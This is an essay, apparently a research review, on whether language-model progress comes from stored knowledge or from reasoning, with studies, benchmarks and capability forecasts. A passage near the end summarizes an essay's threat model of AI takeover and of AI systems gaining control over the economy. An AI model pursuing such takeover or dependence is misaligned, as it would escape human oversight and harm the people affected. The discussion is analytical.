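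On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, the same model scored 78.0% from memory and 76.0% when given the relevant Wikipedia page. The model already knew most of the answers, and with a long page it also had to find the right sentence. The difference between the two scores therefore combines the gain from added facts with the loss from having to read the page, so it can understate how many facts the model was missing. Web search also complicates the comparison, because the model has to choose what to search for and may find the answer stated outright.

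A tester can also supply procedures. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that collects methods from worked solutions and retrieves suitable ones for each new problem. Several open models improved at mathematics, science and coding, so they had evidently failed some problems because they lacked a method that they could carry out once they had it.

It is less clear that a model keeps the benefit when the methods are gone. In *From Execution to Capability* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model learned from solutions that a stronger model had written with the help of procedures, then took a test without the procedures. It solved three of 30 held-out scientific problems (10%), compared with two (6.7%) after training on ordinary solutions and one (3.3%) before any of this training. On the individual steps of these problems, the model did slightly worse than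 before the training.

### More parameters or more data

Developers with a fixed budget have to choose between a larger model and more training text, because the computation needed is roughly

computation = 6 × parameters × tokens.

A budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations can train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 200 million parameters on 5 billion. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) asked whether the best balance between model size and training data is the same for knowledge and for reasoning. They thought reasoning was too hard to define, so they used programming as a stand-in. At each of nine budgets, they trained models of different sizes, measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answers, and looked for the size that did best.

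Models did best on knowledge questions with more parameters than the usual rule for choosing model size recommends, and best on programming with more data. The team first noticed this on one group of tests, then confirmed it on a second group they had set aside.

The training text could have produced this difference, since 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% was code, so Roberts and colleagues varied both shares. The best model size for each skill rose as that skill's share of the text grew, but at equal shares knowledge still needed more parameters. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code. But they could run this check only at the smallest compute budget, and programming also requires facts, such as the names of commands. Tests that covered many programming languages favoured larger models than tests in Python alone, perhaps because models have to memorize the rarer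 languages more like facts.

The result fits ADeLe's finding that knowledge scores follow model size more closely than reasoning scores do.

### How much a parameter can hold

Storing facts takes up some of a model's limited capacity. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues estimated that capacity by training small models on random strings of bits. Random bits contain no pattern, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. As the team added more strings, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier tested models on facts from invented biographies. They found a limit of about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and closer to 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

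At 2 bits per parameter, a billion-parameter model could store 250 megabytes. A date of birth within a 180-year span takes about 16 bits, so the model could hold about 125 million birth dates if it stored only the dates, without names.

A procedure takes much less space to store than a list of its results. There are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, and storing every sum would take about 9 million bits. The method taught in schools covers all of them, and it needs no extra space to cover longer numbers.

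In 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that would give up most encyclopedic knowledge in exchange for ability and look facts up when needed. It would not store the date William the Conqueror's reign ended, but it would vaguely recognize the name and could look up the date.

The estimates of capacity make this plausible for isolated facts like dates. But recognizing the name already requires stored knowledge, and a model has to know roughly what exists before it can look for it. GPT-5.6 Sol's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture relied on a theorem from the 1970s about labelling edges, and a model that had never learned the theorem might not have known to search for it. The core would also have to contain many procedures. Its minimum size depends on how many it needs, which the capacity estimates do not measure.

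### Removing the parameters that recite

Merullo and colleagues tried to remove memorized text from a model. Their method uses curvature, which is how sharply a model's prediction error rises when its parameters change slightly in a given direction.

A small shift in the wrong direction spoils a memorized passage, but different passages depend on different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single passage and 0 for 999 others, while another has a curvature of 1 for all 1,000. Averaged over the passages, the first direction has a curvature of 0.1 and the second a curvature of 1. Averaging therefore makes directions that only a few passages depend on look flatter than directions that many texts share.

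To find the flat directions, the team ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo 2 and recorded how the inputs to a layer varied together and how the error signals at its output varied together. They used these records to split the layer's weights into components, each linking one pattern of input to one pattern of output, and to estimate the curvature of each. They kept the components with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this in three of the model's layers, which they chose using a list of memorized passages. Finding the components did not require such a list.

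| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorized training text | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% |
| GSM8K word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| TriviaQA from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| TriviaQA with the Wikipedia page | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Working out who is lying | 82.4% | 82.8% |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

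The edit nearly eliminated recitation but left some logical reasoning intact. Providing the Wikipedia page had lowered the original model's score by 2 points, but it raised the edited model's score by 7. This is what we would expect if the edit had removed facts but not the ability to use them.

Some of the other results are weaker evidence that reasoning was preserved. The model's score for tracking seven shuffled objects rose from 15.2% to 16.8%, but guessing would give about 14%, so the model had hardly any ability to lose.

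Arithmetic is an awkward case because most people would count it as reasoning. In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorized many sums, or that exact calculation may depend on specialized components that the model rarely uses for other text. They cannot tell which explanation is right, and they acknowledge that the flat directions may contain precise and sophisticated mechanisms.

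The edit also affected some facts more than others. Accuracy on countries' largest cities barely changed, while accuracy on the heads of companies fell by 78% of its original level. Facts about largest cities appear in far more text. This suggests that the method separates what a model uses often from what it uses rarely, which only roughly matches the division between reasoning and knowledge, because the edit may leave very common facts intact and remove rarely used procedures.

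### Disabling one ability at a time

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, aimed at particular abilities. They chose ten, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and long-term knowledge, and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Human experts who saw a sample picked the intended ability 92% of the time. For each ability, the team then found the parameters whose removal should most affect performance on its questions, set the top 1% or so to zero, and gave the damaged model ten ordinary benchmarks. They measured the damage as

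impact = (score before − score after) / (score before − chance).

An impact of 1 means that the model fell to the level of guessing, and 0 means that nothing changed.

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, performance on GSM8K depended most on long-term knowledge and on understanding how things in a text relate to one another. Quantitative reasoning mattered only moderately, although GSM8K consists of mathematics problems. Removing the parameters for long-term knowledge raised the model's score on LogiQA, a logic test, by a point or two. Kim and colleagues think outside knowledge leads the model towards plausible answers that do not follow from the text.

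These profiles would be good evidence if each removal damaged only the ability it targeted, but another result casts doubt on that. Removing the "quantitative reasoning" parameters lowered the score on GSM8K's mathematics problems from 77.3% to 74.2%, an impact of 0.04, and the score on a quiz of factual questions from 17.9% to 13.6%, an impact of 0.24. The impact on the factual quiz was six times as large, so "quantitative" is a poor description of these parameters. All the diagnostic questions are short texts with four options, so the method may partly pick out parameters for reading such texts. Setting the same number of randomly chosen parameters to zero would show how much of the impact is general damage.

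### Tracing answers to training documents

Instead of damaging a model, researchers can ask which training documents made an answer more likely. The exact way to find out is to remove one document, train the model again and compare, which is far too expensive to do millions of times. An influence function estimates the result from a single trained model:

influence = answer's gradient × inverse curvature × document's gradient.

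A gradient here is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make a text more probable. If the gradients for the document and the answer point the same way, training on the document probably helped to produce the answer.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) estimated how 5 million pretraining documents influenced two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 35 billion. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematics questions, such as the value of (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points.

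| The 500 most influential documents contained the answer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematics questions | 7% | 0% |

Text that showed a method influenced the mathematical reasoning. Answers to some of the steps also appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but they had little influence. Documents that gave the slope formula or a program for it were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even when the numbers differed, whereas different factual questions mostly depended on different documents.

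This suggests that the models were applying a stored procedure rather than retrieving stored answers. The 5 million documents were only a small sample of the training data, so the documents that mattered most could have been missing. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also found that questions with similar wording but no reasoning mostly did not share their influential documents. But they tested only three kinds of easy mathematics, which the models could do reliably.

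*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) later tested the tracing method itself. It trained small models with and without the sentences that should teach a given fact or point of grammar, then checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences. On average they did. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences were ones that should teach it, but for facts the best figure was 35%. In a model trained on Wikipedia, two thirds of the top sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned Paris or France but not both.

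That weakens Ruis and colleagues' finding about facts more than their finding about mathematics. A model may piece together some facts from indirect evidence, and influence functions may also miss documents that state them. Two other studies help explain when tracing fails. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports that a plain text search often beat influence methods in earlier tests because the question and the document shared words, and that influence methods did better once the testers removed this advantage. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses invented facts and rules so that their only sources are known, and finds that repeated information and distracting text make tracing less accurate. Common procedures appear in many documents, so they may be especially hard to trace to any one.

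A more direct test is to train a model on procedures that contain no facts about the world. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that when models first learned from the output of simple algorithms, particular kinds of this data improved particular skills. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), an early stage of this training also raised scores on HellaSwag and on a set of easy science questions. The HellaSwag gain is striking because factor analysis had grouped that benchmark with tests of knowledge and reading. Perhaps the procedural training made the model better at learning from the ordinary text that followed.

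### Does reinforcement learning create reasoning?

If pretraining supplies procedures, reinforcement learning might only teach a model to use them more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this is what happens. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by letting each one try a problem many times and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that succeeds with probability *p* on each try will solve the problem within *k* tries with probability

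1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

An invented example with two problems shows why the number of tries matters.

| Model | Chance on problem 1 | Chance on problem 2 | Average with 1 try | Average with 128 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual puzzles. The trained models solved more problems with one try, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries. The original models could also already produce the chains of thought that the trained models wrote. By contrast, learning from a stronger model's solutions did allow a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

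Lucky guesses cannot explain much of this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of them. In programming, a wrong program would almost never pass every test by luck.

Memorized answers are a more serious worry. One of the models, the mathematical version of Qwen2.5, had probably seen two of the benchmarks, MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME, in training. With enough tries, the original model may reproduce a partly memorized solution, including valid steps. Some of its apparent reasoning ability would then be recall.

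*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoided that problem by using a small world in which the researchers knew everything the model had learned. Its rules replace strings of letters with single letters. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" shrinks to "bc" and then to "a". During pretraining the model saw only single steps like these. In reinforcement learning it had to reduce a long string to one letter, and it earned a reward only if that letter was right.

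The output limit was too short to solve the harder problems one step at a time. In the two hardest groups, the original model failed every problem even with 1,024 tries, while the trained model solved them reliably with 16. The trained model had learned to combine steps, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", and it reused these combinations on later problems. Another model, trained only to imitate its own successful attempts, improved faster at first but then stalled. It copied invalid shortcuts that happened to occur in successful attempts, whereas reinforcement learning also discouraged whatever was more common in the failures.

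In a similar experiment, Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, was trained to simplify logical circuits. The result was similar, and the shortcuts the model learned also worked with new variables. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can go beyond the original model's abilities.

The letter experiment shows that reinforcement learning can build new procedures out of old ones. It shows less about problems that the original model could not solve at all, because that model might have solved some of the hard ones step by step with a longer output limit.

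Part of the dispute is about words. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will find the whole solution about once in 170,000 tries, so a tester who stops after 1,024 tries will almost certainly conclude that the model can't solve the problem. If training raises each step to 95%, the model succeeds 60% of the time. One researcher could correctly say that training made existing steps more reliable, and another could correctly say that the model can now solve a problem that was out of its reach.

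Yue and colleagues make the stronger claim that training does not extend what a model can solve. This is best read as a finding about the training they tested, because they studied open models with at most 32 billion parameters in early 2025 and called for longer training and better exploration.

### How cleanly the two come apart

Neuropsychologists are most confident that two abilities are separate when one injury damages the first and spares the second, and another injury does the reverse. Merullo and colleagues' edit provides half of this evidence, since it removed facts but left some logical reasoning. The other half would be an edit that damaged reasoning but spared factual recall. Kim and colleagues removed parameters for quantitative reasoning, but this lowered performance on a factual quiz more than on mathematics problems. Sparing recall may be hard, because a model needs general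 mechanisms to understand a question before it can retrieve anything, and an edit that destroyed them would ruin its recall as well.

The boundary can also move during training, because a model can switch from memorized examples to a general rule, as Beckmann and Queloz describe. A model that is larger or trained for longer than OLMo 2 might do arithmetic with a rule it uses across many texts, in which case the same edit might not affect its arithmetic.

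Facts are the easiest part of a model's knowledge to separate from its reasoning, because a document can supply many of them. Written methods can also replace some stored procedures, but the model still has to carry them out. For example, the edited OLMo 2 had the right method for counting the sheep but got the addition wrong.

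## What the distinction changes in forecasts

Forecasters disagree about how far AI will improve partly because they disagree about what has improved so far. Those who think models mostly absorb what people have written worry about the supply of text, while those who think models have learned to reason expect gains on problems that no text covers. Both groups can now compare their expectations with several years of results.

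### The length of tasks that models can finish

The best-known of these results come from METR, a research nonprofit. Kwa, West and colleagues timed professionals on software and research tasks and gave models the same tasks (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025). They defined a model's time horizon as how long people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Models usually work several times faster than people.

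The horizon comes from an S-shaped curve like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success drops as tasks get longer. On METR's original tasks, *β* averaged about 0.6. A model with a two-hour horizon should then complete 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

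These averages hide large differences between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

From 2019 to early 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, and from 2024 perhaps every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, which means it grows about tenfold a year.

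### When human text runs out

According to one argument, models improve by absorbing human knowledge from text, and the supply of human-written text is limited. Once developers have used all of that text, the argument goes, improvement must slow.

In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they projected that developers would exhaust all public human text between 2026 and 2032. We are now inside that window, and task horizons are growing faster than they did when text was plentiful.

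The argument fails because text is not the only source of improvement. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by learning from its own attempts. AlphaGo Zero had already learned go this way in 2017 by playing against itself, and within days it surpassed what human players had worked out over centuries. A forecaster who believed that models only store what people wrote had no reason to expect similar progress in mathematics or programming.

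A better version of the argument concerns computing power instead of text. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that the tenfold yearly pace would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds only 9% to a developer's total computing if it starts at 1% of the budget, but 450% if it starts at half. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet, but the predicted period has another year left.

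The original argument also remains plausible for knowledge that nobody has written down and no automatic check can supply, such as how a particular company's software came to be the way it is. METR designed its tasks to exclude such knowledge. The tasks are self-contained, and the people who set the times know as little about the project as a new hire.

### From checkable answers to judgement

The optimistic argument also begins with reinforcement learning. Models have become much better at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Optimists hold that the models have improved at reasoning in general, that work without checkable answers needs the same reasoning, and that the gains will therefore carry over to that work.

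The claim about general reasoning is the weak point. A model rewarded on a million programming problems may have learned programming procedures that are of little use in choosing a research topic. METR's November update tested this with tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

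These results show how well models do now, but the argument is about how fast they improve. A single test may not distinguish a skill that is permanently out of reach from one that is two years behind. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found such a lag when it estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's self-driving software. In early 2025, horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for programming and mathematics, but they were growing about as fast, which put them roughly two years behind. The self-driving horizon grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any domain.

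Most of those benchmarks had answers that a computer could check. The Remote Labor Index is a better test of the argument because people judge the results. It gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

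This is the strongest evidence for the optimists, but it doesn't show that general reasoning caused the gain. Freelance work pays, so developers have good reason to train on similar projects. A client's brief also specifies much of what a researcher has to decide alone.

OpenAI's figures on its own research suggest that whether an answer can be checked is a poor guide to which tasks models can do today. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The rate for code was lower even though tests can check at least part of what a program does, while monitoring a training run seems to call for judgement.

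The overall figure is also much lower than METR's curve implies. With *β* at 0.6, a model with a horizon of one working week should complete about 90% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's tasks arise in the middle of real projects, so some of the gap probably comes from context that the agents did not have. If so, lack of project knowledge limits the agents on these tasks, and better reasoning would help only if it made them better at finding that knowledge.

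### What each view predicts

The two views make different predictions for new domains, small models and tasks without training data.

| Case | If gains come from stored knowledge | If gains come from general reasoning | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| New domains | Gains only where developers collected data | Similar gains everywhere | Similar growth in most, but from very different levels |
| Small models | Weak at everything | Good reasoning, few facts | Good reasoning, few facts |
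| Tasks without training data | Failure | Success | New games and open conjectures solved, no useful evaluations designed |

Together, the small distilled models that Zhou and colleagues rated with ADeLe, the games of ARC-AGI-3, and the open conjectures show that models do not improve only by storing more facts and answers.

Stored procedures remain a possible explanation, because they are compact enough for small models and also work on new problems. The uneven performance across domains fits this explanation better than it fits a single reasoning ability, because a model would have good procedures for programming long before it had any for using a mouse. The similar growth rates fit both explanations, since a single reasoning ability could be improving performance in every domain, or developers could be working on all the domains at once.

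ADeLe's separate scales allow a more direct comparison. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab plotted the scores of 21 models against their release dates. It sorted the 18 scales into ten groups, kept the models that matched or beat everything released earlier, and fitted a straight line to each group. Knowledge and reasoning scores both rose, and the lines fitted well except on the attention and searching scale. If stored knowledge had accounted for all the gains, the reasoning scores should have lagged behind.

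The Lab also used results from an international test of 13- and 14-year-olds to place a good student (about the top 20%) on seven of the ten groups. Models reached that student's level on all seven between mid-2023 and mid-2024. They have since passed level 5, the highest in the set, on every group.

One scale, Volume, can be compared with METR's results. Above the lowest levels, each step up means a competent person would need ten times as long, so a straight-line rise in scores over time means exponential growth in task length, the pattern METR found. But the questions are all text, the sample includes no Claude models, and scores above 5 are rough estimates.

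### Two opposite lessons from human evolution

Some forecasters look to human history instead. If people outdid other apes because of cumulative culture, as Henrich argues, then that history may be weak evidence of what a very intelligent machine could do by itself.

The online essay *Limits to Learning* takes this furthest. It argues that individual people are hardly more intelligent than chimpanzees, and that our advantage comes from copying what others have already found out. It holds that new knowledge comes only from trial and error, because most new ideas fail and nobody can tell which ones will work without trying them. It concludes that no single system, however well it reasons, could succeed at something as unprecedented as taking over the world without first failing in ways people would notice. To illustrate the argument, it asks whether you would rather have the next fifty years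 of research papers today or an IQ of 200.

The claim about chimpanzees is too strong. Children outperform other apes by age four, and nobody knows how much of that advantage comes from other people. A commenter also objected that intelligence affects how fast someone learns, and that some people are far better than others at copying ideas and applying them in new ways. If so, two systems with the same data could differ greatly.

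The claim about trial and error holds in some fields but not others. The author accepts that it fails for go, where self-play supplies unlimited data, but treats go as a special case because people designed the game. Mathematics now looks like another exception. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture without new observations of the world. It needed only many attempts and a way to find the mistakes in them. The claim is much more plausible in medicine or politics, where a trial can take years and a mistake can hurt people.

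Even if the argument is right about a single system, it offers little reassurance, because developers can run thousands of copies. The essay makes the same point, and the main risk it describes is that groups of AI systems running part of the economy will build up a culture of their own, until people can no longer manage without these systems.

Other forecasters conclude the opposite, that AI may improve suddenly. They rely on the mathematical model in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, in which larger brains and learning from others reinforce each other. Under the right conditions, including accurate copying and an environment where extra knowledge is useful, a species' brain size and knowledge grow rapidly. Apes had been learning from experience for millions of years before one lineage became good enough at learning from others for this to happen. AI systems might cross a similar threshold,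 after which each would build on what the others had found.

The analogy depends on why our ancestors needed to learn from one another. In the model, the resources a brain needs rise faster than its size. Suppose they equal the square of the number of discoveries the brain makes by itself. One brain that makes ten discoveries needs 100 units, while ten brains that make one each need 10 in total, which leaves plenty for copying. If a computer system's needs rise only in proportion to its size, one large system also needs 10 units, and copying only adds to that total. People also die and take their knowledge with them, whereas a developer can keep an AI model's parameters indefinitely. AI may therefore have less to gain from social learning than our ancestors did.

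It may also have made much of that gain already. Pretraining is learning from other people on an enormous scale. Before models could reason well, it had given them most of what humanity had written, which reverses the order in the evolutionary story. Progress since then has been fast, but neither METR's time horizons nor the ADeLe scales show a single sudden jump.

Henrich is more cautious than either group. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2025, Dwarkesh Patel put to him the case for a jump, which was that AI systems could copy everything they know, talk to everyone at once and grow in number without limit. Henrich agreed that AI had great potential to expand the collective brain, but worried that such a system would lose the chance meetings and copying mistakes behind many inventions. It might also be too uniform and face too few of the shocks, such as wars and epidemics, that force societies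 to change. Perfect copying could preserve a way of working after conditions had changed, although he thought keeping many variants would fix this. He also wondered how developers would cope with running out of training data, and said he had no strong opinions about any of it.

He also remarks that in models of cultural evolution, the best way to learn depends on how fast the environment changes. Instincts work best when it changes slowly, and copying the previous generation works best at moderate speeds. When change is very fast, individuals have to work things out for themselves because their elders' knowledge is out of date. If AI speeds up change, stored human knowledge should become less valuable and reasoning more valuable, for people as well as machines.

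### Scales without natural units

All these forecasts extend a trend, which makes sense only if the index keeps measuring the same thing. Otherwise the results can mislead, as in Flynn's paradox, where extending IQ gains backwards makes half the adults of 1900 look intellectually disabled.

METR's index has changed several times. In January 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Even so, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In March, correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). The November update added longer tasks again.

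The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more robust than the horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which often come from only a few attempts. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

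The mix of knowledge and reasoning in an index can also shift. Epoch's index began to rise faster around mid-2024, at about the time that reasoning models and a wave of new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems arrived. If the new benchmarks concentrate on what new models do best, the index gives more weight to reasoning and progress seems to speed up. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

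METR's time horizons began growing faster at about the same time, but this may not be independent confirmation, because both charts could have the same distortion. The easiest quarter of METR's tasks are very short software actions, and leading models were then moving beyond them to longer tasks that probably separate models more sharply.

Even an index that stays perfectly consistent could not tell us whether progress is speeding up, because capability has no natural unit. Physics gives a reason to treat every degree of temperature as an equal step, but nothing similar makes the step from 130 to 140 on a capability index equal to the step from 150 to 160. Three invented scales rank the same three models in the same order.

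| Scale | Model of year 0 | Model of year 1 | Model of year 2 | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 140 | 160 | Twice as fast in the second year |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | Steady |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1.4 | Slowing |

Scale B is the logarithm of A after subtracting 120 and dividing by 10, and C is the square root of B. If all we know is which model is better, we have no reason to prefer one scale to another.

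METR's horizons may not avoid this problem either. An hour is a real unit, but here it measures task length, and ability may not grow in proportion to that. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Counting doublings seems more sensible, and it turns the exponential curve into a straight line.

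Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated how hard each task was for the models and let difficulty vary flexibly with the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

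Claims that progress is accelerating depend more than other claims on a measurement scale with equal steps. The most important recent example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

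The doubling partly reflects progress on Epoch's index, so it depends on whether a point near the top of the index is worth as much as a point lower down. Comparing development times would avoid this problem. If a laboratory needs six months to get from one model to a particular better one with AI's help, and would have needed twelve without it, AI has doubled its speed whichever capability scale is used. But nobody can observe the same laboratory working without AI, so the twelve months has to be an estimate. METR had access to internal evidence that may be relevant to such an estimate, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and outsiders cannot check it.

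### How earlier forecasts fared

Kwa and colleagues predicted in March 2025 that, if the trend held for real software work, AI would be able to do many month-long tasks within five years. That forecast now looks too slow. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. By September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out, the record would have reached about 10 hours if it had doubled every seven months, or 35 hours if it had doubled every four. Astra's actual horizon was a working week, close to the faster projection. At the current rate, AI would reach month-long tasks about seven months after Astra.

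People who knew this trend well still underestimated it. On 14 January 2026, when the record was about five hours, a forecaster who soon joined METR published predictions for the year. The next month, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the forecaster judged the software predictions much too conservative.

Chollet's forecasts relied most directly on the distinction between knowledge and reasoning. In June 2024 he told Patel that larger language models were acquiring more stored programs without becoming more intelligent, and that OpenAI had probably set back progress towards general intelligence by five to ten years. He was right that reasoning was missing, since models that had only grown larger and trained on more text still failed his puzzles. But he badly overestimated how long it would take to add. Six months later o3, which was still a language model, solved most of the puzzles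 after being trained to reason at length.

In December 2024, ARC Prize predicted that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, while a smart person could score over 95% without training. The prediction about o3 was right, since *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported a score of 3%. The prediction about people was probably too generous, judging by how the average participant did. AI systems solved most of the test within two years.

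Chollet also proposed a test that doesn't set a date. He wrote that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can still invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. The test needs no unit of measurement, and it doesn't matter whether a model succeeds through knowledge or reasoning. But the result depends on how hard people look for such tasks. GPT-6 Astra nearly solved ARC-AGI-3 within six months of its launch, yet two months later METR's researchers could still find work that they did well and models did badly. That work was designing an AI evaluation, which isn't easy for ordinary people, so it doesn't meet Chollet's criterion.
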